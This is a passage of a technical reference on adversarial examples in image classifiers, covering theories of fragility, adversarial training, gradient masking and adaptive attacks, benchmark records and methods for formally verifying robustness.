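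One part of the argument is easy to prove. In ordinary training, each step changes a first-layer unit's weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If a border pixel is black in every training image, its value is always zero, so its weight keeps its random starting value. Brightening that pixel then affects the network through a weight that training never changed. More generally, if all the training inputs lie in a flat subspace, the part of each first-layer weight vector at right angles to that subspace stays random. In those directions, the network can keep the steepness that Bartlett and colleagues found in random networks.

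Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would gradually remove these leftover weights, but it also shrinks useful ones. Goodfellow and colleagues found that even a small amount in the first layer left an MNIST network with an error rate above 5 per cent on its training data, and smaller amounts didn't improve accuracy. Leftover weights also can't explain why the network's output changes steeply in directions where the data do vary.

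So far, proofs that trained networks have adversarial examples cover only simple cases. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) credits Vardi and colleagues and Melamed and colleagues with showing this for two-layer networks. Montanari and Wu describe a proof for two-layer ReLU networks that assumes the trained network classifies every training example correctly. It applies when the number of training examples is well below √d, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, while the training set has 50,000 images.

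Robust alternatives exist in such cases if the training points are random. A few random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other and therefore far apart, so Yang and colleagues' construction, which gives a robust classifier for any well-separated data, applies to them. But training may not find a robust classifier even when one exists.

Training can even move a network away from a robust solution. Gilmer and colleagues designed a small network with squared units whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, so they could calculate exactly whether it made any errors on either sphere. They started with weights that classified every point correctly, then trained the network in the usual way. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. The loss falls when the network becomes more confident about typical points, even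 if it misclassifies a few untypical ones. When they trained the same design from random weights on unlimited data, it reached a perfect solution, so this kind of training doesn't always produce adversarial examples.

### Too few parameters

Perhaps ordinary networks are too small to be robust. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020) that a two-layer network with k units that fits n typical data points must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k). If so, keeping the Lipschitz constant from growing with n would take about one unit per data point, whereas fitting the data alone takes only about one unit for every d points, where d is the input dimension.

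Bubeck and Sellke extended the idea to networks of any depth in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). For a model with p parameters, their law of robustness states that

L ≥ ε · √(nd/p), up to constants and logarithms.

L is the Lipschitz constant, n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. Here ε is how far the model's average squared error on the training data falls below the label noise level, not a radius. A model with ε > 0 has therefore memorized some of the noise.

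The argument compares how hard noise is to fit with how many functions the model can represent:

1. On suitable high-dimensional data, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant. It typically varies by only about L/√d.
2. The chance that one such function, fixed in advance, matches the noise in n labels is therefore tiny, at most about exp(−c·ε²nd/L²), where c is a small constant.
3. A model with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring a logarithm in the exponent.
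4. One of them can match the noise only if p is at least about ε²nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

To keep L around 1, a model therefore needs about nd parameters, instead of the roughly n that are enough to memorize labels. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million.

The law applies only if the labels contain noise and the model fits some of it, so it doesn't cover a model that learns a simple rule from clean labels. The weights must also not be extremely large, and the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains as requiring every function with a modest Lipschitz constant to stay close to its average on nearly all inputs. The original proof used squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues have extended the law to common classification losses.

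The lower limit on L depends heavily on the condition placed on the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) shows that without isoperimetry, the factor d disappears from the limit. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) covers an intermediate case, where large deviations from the average are rare, but not as rare as isoperimetry requires. The original law still holds in this case if the model has no more than a modest number of parameters per training example. With more parameters than that, the lower limit on L falls faster as p grows, and for some kinds of data this weaker limit is the best possible.

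| Assumption about the inputs | Lower limit on L for large models | Parameters needed for L ≈ 1 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | ε√(nd/p) | 154 million |
| Exponentially rare deviations (Peter) | εn√d/p | 2.8 million |
| Bounded inputs only (Wu, Huang and Zhang) | ε√(n/p) | 50,000 |

The last column assumes ε = 1 and ignores constants and logarithms, so it is useful mainly for comparing rows. Nobody knows which row best describes photographs.

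Ordinary networks also seem much steeper than the law requires. The law assumes inputs of length about 1, but a CIFAR-10 image with values around 0.5 has a length of about 28. In the earlier ResNet-56 example, the margin fell to zero within a distance of 0.07, which is 0.0025 after rescaling the image to length 1. If we count the whole margin as 1, the average slope is about 400. For a model with a million parameters, even the strongest version of the law requires a Lipschitz constant of only about 12, before including the proof's small constants. The comparison is rough because the law covers networks with one output and this one has ten. Still, it suggests that a shortage of parameters isn't the main reason this network is so steep.

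Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. One becomes robust once it has about nd parameters, while the other remains fragile at every size. Bartlett and colleagues add that a large Lipschitz constant alone doesn't explain why adversarial examples are so common and so easy to find. A large constant means only that the function is steep somewhere, possibly far from most inputs.

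Researchers have proved most of the original two-layer conjecture. Bubeck and colleagues proved it when n is about as large as d, and *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proved it for networks with bounded weights. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved it, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLU networks with weights of any size.

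Earlier proofs counted the possible settings of the weights, which works only when the weights are limited. Shmalo counted the functions themselves. A two-layer ReLU network is flat except for folds along certain planes. Folds along different planes can't cancel each other everywhere, so a function with a small Lipschitz constant can have only gentle folds, however large the weights are. It is still unknown whether the logarithm is necessary, and much of the conjecture remains open for smooth activation functions. Bubeck and Sellke found a counterexample to the law for three-layer networks with unlimited weights.

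### Features that share dimensions

A recent hypothesis connects fragility to how networks store information. A layer with 500 units can represent more than 500 features, such as "has fur" or "is a wheel", if each feature is a direction in the space of the units' values and the directions are not all at right angles to each other. Researchers call this superposition. It works on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, so they seldom interfere.

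An attacker can activate many overlapping features together. Suppose one feature has an inner product of 0.1 with each of a hundred others. Raising each of the others by 0.05 shifts the reading of the first by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same addition of small aligned effects, but here the overlaps between features determine which directions are sensitive.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on an artificial task in which they could calculate the true class after any perturbation. Each input value counts as evidence for one of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network must compress the input into m numbers before choosing a class.

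When m was smaller than k, the classes had to share dimensions and adversarial examples appeared. The perturbations PGD found closely matched the ones calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When m equalled k, each class had its own direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When features tend to occur together in the data, a network arranges them so that they interfere less, which makes the arrangements in separately trained networks more alike. Only 5 per cent of attacks transferred when the inputs were uncorrelated, compared with 98 per cent when the inputs were strongly correlated and the arrangements were nearly identical.

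The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's effect on the classes it did not target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The network with two dimensions classified 58.7 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 89.3 per cent for the network with ten. Overlap between classes therefore explained attacks well in a badly cramped network but poorly in a more ordinary one, which attacks could still fool. Overlap in earlier layers may matter more, but it is much harder to measure.

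In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied small networks that store 100 features in 20 units. They found that more superposition generally meant more vulnerability and, conversely, that training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. However, vulnerability dropped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

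For an 18-layer ImageNet network, they had to rely on an indirect measure. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's values from a small number of active features, and found that the reconstructions were more accurate for robust networks than for ordinary ones. They take this as a sign of less superposition and couldn't think of another explanation. But robust networks may represent less information, which would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap. In an ordinary network, PGD perturbations raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks activate many features together.

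Gorton and Lewis suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they can't change it directly in a full-size network to see whether robustness changes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a formula for attacks based on superposition doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to produce adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

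### Which explanations can be true together

Near-linearity is compatible with almost every other account, because it mainly explains how attacks succeed. Montanari and Wu point out that the geometrical theorems show why adversarial examples are common but not why a single gradient step finds them. A nearly linear function with a large gradient would explain why one step is enough. The random-weight theorems fit well with the account based on free directions, since the function can stay as steep as it was at initialization along a direction that training never affects. The law of robustness and the superposition hypothesis both imply that a network with too little capacity for its task will be vulnerable to small perturbations.

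Shamir and colleagues think that their account complements that of Ilyas and colleagues, and that non-robust patterns correspond to directions off the image surface. But the two accounts differ on how a network changes when it learns to resist attacks. If non-robust patterns are the cause, the network should learn to rely on different patterns, whereas if dimples are the cause, it should keep nearly the same boundary and deepen the dimples. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network's features should overlap less. Gorton and Lewis's results support a change in what the network represents, although their evidence for full-size networks is indirect.

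The geometrical account conflicts with the others on how robustness relates to test errors. On the two spheres, a classifier already near the limit can become more robust only by making fewer errors. The other accounts allow robustness to improve at the same error rate, and Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that training against attacks has achieved this on real images. High-dimensional geometry gives small, aligned changes a large effect, but image classifiers don't have to be as fragile as they are.

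The deepest disagreement is over whether the fragility comes from the data or from the network. If non-robust patterns in the data cause it, any network that learns to use them will be fragile, however wide it is. If superposition causes it, the same data should give a robust network once every feature has its own direction. Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task is an example of fragility caused by superposition, because its data contain no misleading patterns and the fragility disappeared when the network was wide enough. Prach and Lampert's data are an example of fragility caused by the data, because a network that reads only the one tiny feature is fragile even though no features overlap.

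Each cause can therefore produce adversarial examples by itself. To find out which matters more in ordinary image classifiers, researchers would have to reduce the overlap in a full-size network without changing its training data or accuracy, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

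## Robustness measured by attack

The most successful way to make a network resist small perturbations is to attack it during training, a method called adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8 grey levels, this method has raised accuracy under a strong attack from zero to about 75 per cent. That figure is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. Better attacks have lowered many such figures, some drastically.

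### Training on the worst perturbation found

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss J small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small at the worst point in the ε-ball around each image:

minimise over θ the average, over training examples (x, y), of max J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is training against it. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single signed step as the attack, and Mądry and colleagues replaced it with PGD. A typical training loop on CIFAR-10 now works like this:

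1. Take a batch of one or two thousand labelled training images.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD on each image from a random starting point, usually for 10 steps of 2 grey levels within a radius of 8.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch, searching for new perturbations because the weights have changed.

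With the search, each training step takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, then attacked each version at several radii with an improved version of PGD. The adversarial training used a radius of 8 grey levels.

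| Attack radius (grey levels) | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 94.36% | 84.59% |
| 1 | 49.09% | 81.10% |
| 2 | 4.86% | 77.72% |
| 4 | 0.00% | 68.88% |
| 8 | 0.00% | 49.12% |

Adversarial training greatly improved robustness at every radius, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost 10 points. The protection weakens beyond the training radius, and accuracy fell to 11.97 per cent at 16 grey levels.

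Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because PGD can miss the highest loss in the ball. This bound can fall either because the network has become more robust or because the search has become worse at finding harmful perturbations. For example, networks trained against a single signed step often fail against attacks with many steps.

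### Defences that only hindered the search

A defence can make gradients useless without making the network robust. Suppose a designer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10 grey levels before passing the image to an ordinary network. A very small change to a pixel now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. The label still changes when enough pixels cross a rounding threshold. An attacker can get around the defence by using the gradient of the network without the rounding step.

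Researchers call this problem gradient masking. They call an attack designed to defeat a particular defence an adaptive attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies, including one by Athalye and colleagues (2018), showing that many proposed methods for training robust networks were ineffective.

The pattern continued in 2024 with a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which had withstood several strong attacks. It combines predictions from several layers of a network that receives the image at several resolutions with random noise added. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the randomness and the way the defence combined predictions were masking the gradient. Standard adaptive techniques reduced its accuracy under attack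 at 8 grey levels from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

Their own first version had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit. Mistakes like this are fairly easy to catch, because anyone with the perturbed images can measure the perturbations and run the network again. Noticing that an attack has missed an adversarial example is much harder.

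### A common test and the current records

When researchers choose and tune the attacks on their own defences, a badly tuned attack makes the defence seem more robust than it is. AutoAttack reduces this problem by running four different attacks with no settings to tune. They include improved versions of PGD, as well as Square, a random search that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare networks at fixed radii. It also restricts which networks it accepts, to exclude defences that only hinder gradient-based attacks.

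In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 186 adversarially trained entries on RobustBench, the newest from 2024. Researchers still rely on the leaderboard. Reznik and colleagues, for example, used its ranking to choose 17 of the classifiers they compared with people.

Even the standard test takes so much computing time that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images and 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100. An attack with fewer steps can miss adversarial examples, which makes a network look more robust than it is.

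In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still described the 74 per cent that Bartoldson and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 as the state of the art. Amini and colleagues have reported a slightly higher figure, as have Wu, Song and colleagues in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*.

| Network | Images and ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
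|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Amini and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.63% | 75.28% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| Amini and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.17% | 44.78% |
| Amini and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.86% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figure is for half the CIFAR radius, so it doesn't show that ImageNet is easier than CIFAR-100.

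The highest figure in each group calls for some caution. Amini and colleagues took networks that others had trained, including Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and added an operation before each activation function. The operation replaces any value that is close to its average over the training images with that average. They argue that small variations around the average carry little information about the class but are useful to an attacker. The operation also makes the gradient zero wherever it replaces a value, and they acknowledge that this masks the gradient.

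They used an 18-layer network to check whether masking explained the improvement. Adding the operation raised the network's accuracy from 57.37 to 60.30 per cent under the Square attack, and from 51.56 to 53.89 per cent under a 50-step PGD attack. An adaptive attack reduced the latter figure only to 53.56 per cent, so most of the gain remained. But on Bartoldson and colleagues' much larger network the gain was only 1.57 points, and a modestly stronger attack could erase it. The differences between the three CIFAR-10 records are too small to show which network is the most robust.

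### Scaling up, and a ceiling near 90 per cent

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. CIFAR-10's training set is small, so they used image generators to enlarge it. They trained their best network on 300 million different generated images, mixed with real ones, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

To predict the effect of scale, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on datasets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images. For a given quality, they fitted the formula

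L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where L is the loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A, B, E and the exponents a and b come from fitting the results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither affects E. Better images lower E, though not to zero. Even with unlimited generated images as good as real ones, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent.

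Within the tested range, the formula was useful for choosing a network's size. It implied that the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its computing budget. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same budget, reached 71.59 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69 per cent for the older one.

The researchers then tested whether people could label the attacked images. Their best network had mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including 632 it got wrong even without perturbation. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an AI model that can describe images, classified the attacked versions. The three people averaged about 64 per cent accuracy. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling.

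Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. A perfect score on the benchmark would therefore require a network to give some images labels that people would reject.

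This is evidence that a radius of 8 grey levels is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, which the earlier MNIST experiments could not show. It is consistent with the finding that people can usually name photographs correctly after perturbations of that size, because CIFAR-10 images are tiny and these perturbations came from attacking a robust network, which tends to produce changes that people notice.

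The match between the two figures near 90 per cent is less convincing than it looks. The three people saw images designed to fool a network rather than people, so their score doesn't measure human robustness to a worst-case attack. The researchers also looked for invalid images only among the network's mistakes. If the attack had turned a picture of a cat into one of a dog and the network still answered "cat", they counted the answer as correct.

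Invalid images also explain only a small part of the network's errors. When they are excluded, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent, but estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46 per cent.

Closing the gap by scaling alone looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times what their best network needed. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024. The estimate extends a curve far beyond the data used to fit it and applies to one family of networks and one way of training them. Wu and colleagues did slightly better with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, so the curve is not the same for every design.

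### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary images than ordinary networks do. Bunzel compared each RobustBench network with published results for ordinary networks. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, 41 had an ordinary counterpart of exactly the same design with a known accuracy, and the robust versions were 7.9 points less accurate on average. The gap was 14.0 points for 10 networks on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points for 30 on ImageNet. The ImageNet gap is probably an underestimate, because the ordinary networks used the original training recipes rather than later, better ones.

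Tsipras and colleagues argue that some of this cost may be unavoidable, even with unlimited data. They construct a task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a normally distributed number with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the class more than 99 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature, which is right 95 per cent of the time.

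An attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y. The more accurate classifier is then wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95 per cent accuracy, because reversing the sign of that feature takes a change of more than 1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − τ, its robust accuracy against such an attacker is at most

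τ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can have at most 19 per cent robust accuracy. The strong feature is misleading for 5 per cent of inputs, and a classifier that errs on only 1 per cent of all inputs can be wrong on at most a fifth of these exceptions. It must therefore usually follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. The attacker shifts the weak features of an ordinary input so that it looks just like an exception from the other class, and the classifier then gives the wrong answer at least four times out of five.

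*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attacker changes too much for the altered inputs in this task to count as proper adversarial examples. In the worked case, suppose an altered input has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.03. An unaltered input with those values would belong to class −1 with odds of about 3.5 million to one. If the data determine the true class, the attack has changed it, and the classifier is right to change its answer. Tsipras and colleagues' argument works if the strong feature stands for what people see and the weak features for patterns that people ignore, because people would then keep the original label.

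Yang and colleagues object that the classes in this task overlap, whereas the classes they measured in the usual image collections are well separated. They conclude that the trade-off on those collections is "not intrinsic" and attribute it to current training methods, though a robust classifier may still be hard to learn from the available images.

There is good evidence that limited data accounts for much of the accuracy lost in adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows that an 18-layer network's robust accuracy on test images peaked partway through adversarial training and then fell, a problem called robust overfitting. More data can help. When Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer only on CIFAR-10 images, it had 77.16 per cent clean accuracy and 56.85 per cent accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When generated images made up 90 per cent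 of the training mix, the figures rose to 94.40 and 73.77 per cent.

Those results show that robust and clean accuracy can improve together, but they do not show that robust networks will match the clean accuracy of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of Wu and colleagues' best network is still 3.7 points below the 99.50 per cent that Bunzel gives for the best ordinary network. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Extra data also helps ordinary training, so it may not close the gap.

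Better training methods have made a smaller difference than scale. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares recent methods on a small 18-layer network. On CIFAR-100, a method from 2023 reaches 52.10 per cent clean accuracy and 24.30 per cent under AutoAttack. The much larger networks in the table of records do far better on both measures.

The choice of radius may also explain some of the lost accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce invalid images too. A network trained on them learns, for example, to label an image a horse when it no longer looks like one, and this could make it worse at recognising ordinary images.

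## Proof by bounding the network's outputs

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A verifier can rule this out by computing bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every input in the ε-ball. If the lower bound on the margin between the correct class and each other class is above zero, no perturbation in the ball can change the label.

### Soundness, completeness and cost

A verifier is sound if everything it claims to have proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question with either a proof or a counterexample. Brau and colleagues note that a verifier may also answer "unknown". A verifier that always gave this answer would be sound but of little use. A complete verifier can also measure how robust an input is by testing one radius after another, with each answer halving the range left to search.

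Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a method that did so for one would give a fast method for all of them.

Logic puzzles are in the same family, and a few ReLUs can turn one into a verification problem. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and one condition of the puzzle is "a or b or not c". The unit ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise. The network has one such unit per condition, and its first output is 1 minus their sum, which equals 1 only if every condition holds. Inputs can also be fractions, so a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables. It is zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1. Proving that no input makes the first output 1 and the second 0 is the same as proving that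 the puzzle has no solution.

A test set in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) uses this connection. It encodes 100 random puzzles, half of them solvable, as networks with one hidden layer. The puzzles have up to 100 variables. Because the correct answers are known in advance, the set can expose bugs in verifiers.

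Checking a network takes a lot of computation because of its ReLUs. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and easy to check. But n undecided units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has 300 units per network, so each network has up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, checking a single property took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of about two minutes per question. Most of the improvement came from finding bounds that rule out huge numbers of patterns at once.

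### Bounding a small network by hand

Consider a network with one input and two units:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

For negative x, the second unit is off and f(x) = x + 1. For positive x, both units are on and f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. So the output ranges from 0 to 1.

Interval bounds track only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These limits are sound but loose, because to reach −1, x would have to be −1 in the first unit and 1 in the second.

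Linear bounds keep the connection to x. Since x + 1 is never negative here, ReLU(x + 1) is exactly x + 1. ReLU(x) bends at zero, so we enclose it between two straight lines:

x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2.

Subtracting the upper line gives f(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is at least 0. Subtracting the lower line gives f(x) ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1. Together, these bounds give the true range, [0, 1].

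Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 never exceeds ReLU(x), and using it as the lower line gives an upper limit of 2 − α on f. The flat line α = 0 gives 2, no better than intervals, and α = 1 gives the exact answer. CROWN, a widely used method, picks each slope by a simple rule and substitutes such lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final limit.

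Zonotopes are a third way to track shared causes. They represent each quantity as a centre plus multiples of a few unknowns between −1 and 1, so multiples of the same unknown can cancel. With x = e₁, the standard enclosure of ReLU(x) is 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂, where e₂ accounts for the error from replacing ReLU's bent graph with a straight band. Then f = 0.75 + 0.5e₁ − 0.25e₂, which lies between 0 and 1.5.

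The remaining option is to split the problem at x = 0. On each half, neither unit switches on or off, so f is exactly linear and its limits are easy to find. Splitting helps plain intervals too, though they still don't account for x cancelling in the right half.

| Method | Range found for f | Proves f > −0.5? | Proves f < 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 | No | No |
| Intervals, split at 0 | 0 to 2 | Yes | No |
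| Zonotope | 0 to 1.5 | Yes | No |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Linear bounds, split at 0 | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes |

Both properties are true of the network, so each "No" is a failure of the method. No sound method can prove a false property such as f > 0.5, and a complete method must eventually find a counterexample, such as x = −0.8, where f = 0.2.

### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers for larger networks combine bounding with splitting, a procedure called branch and bound:

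1. Compute limits on the margin over the whole ball.
2. If the lower limit is above zero, the proof is finished.
3. Otherwise pick a unit whose input could be either positive or negative, and split the problem into a case where the unit is on and one where it is off.
4. Bound each case separately and discard those with a lower limit above zero.
5. Keep splitting the others until none remain, an attack finds a counterexample or time runs out.

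Units whose input keeps the same sign throughout the ball never need splitting. With good bounds, a verifier can often discard a case after a few splits instead of splitting every unit. In the worst case, the number of cases still doubles with each additional split.

For networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu with five, splitting the input region often works better. An image has thousands of input values, so verifiers usually split on the units instead. α,β-CROWN, the strongest tool in the competition, builds the on-off conditions into its linear bounds and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that link several units and exclude combinations of values the network can't produce.

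A complete verifier will eventually reach an answer, but it may not do so within a given time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the verifier PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time". In 2026, with a limit of 100 seconds per question, PyRAT settled 119 of 200 questions about two CIFAR-100 classifiers.

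The computer can also run out of memory, because the usual programs keep all weights and bounding lines on a single graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from the training of large models to spread the weights and bounding lines over several processors.

### Training networks that are easy to bound

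On the same range, the function in the example can also be written as 1 − ReLU(−x). Intervals give exact bounds for this form because ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1, so f does too. Whether a proof succeeds therefore depends on how the network computes its function as well as on the function itself. Relusplitter, a program used to create one of the competition's test sets, makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network so that its outputs stay the same but more units can be either on or off.

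Ordinary training does nothing to make a network's outputs easy to bound. Suppose two linear layers have 1,000 units each and every weight is randomly +0.03 or −0.03. If every input value can move by ε, interval bounds allow each first-layer value to move by 1,000 × 0.03ε = 30ε and each second-layer value by 900ε. A typical second-layer value can actually move by only about 23ε, because no single input change moves every first-layer value by the full 30ε in the worst direction for that output. Each further layer widens the gap between the interval bound and the true range.

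Interval training makes the network's outputs easier to bound. If a layer multiplies its inputs by the weights W and adds constants b, and its inputs lie within r of a centre c, its outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The training program passes these ranges through the network, takes the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for every other class, and computes the loss from those scores. Lowering this loss lowers an upper limit on the true worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training lowers only an estimate from PGD. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

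Intervals are already exact for the two-pixel network from the start of this reference. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ is the worst change for both hidden units, so intervals give a lowest margin of 0.2 − 12ε, which reaches zero at the true boundary distance of 0.0167. Training with intervals favours networks like this one, in which the same input change is worst for different units.

Training with loose interval bounds has often produced better networks than training with tighter bounds. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2022) attributes this partly to how the bounds change during training. CROWN's rule bounds ReLU(x) from below by the line x if the positive part of the range is longer, and by the flat line 0 if the negative part is longer. If x in the example runs from −0.99 to 1, the rule uses x and the upper limit on f is 1. If x runs from −1 to 0.99, the rule uses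 0 and the limit jumps to 1.99, while the interval limit only moves from 2 to 1.99. Gradient-based training works poorly with such jumps, even though CROWN's bound is tighter on average.

Interval training limits what a network can learn, because it restricts the network to forms that intervals can handle. The competition's certifiably trained networks were trained with MTL-IBP, a compromise that mixes the interval loss with the loss on attacked images. Kaulen then tried to verify each network on 10,000 test images with α,β-CROWN, which gives much tighter bounds than those used in training.

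| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven-layer | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
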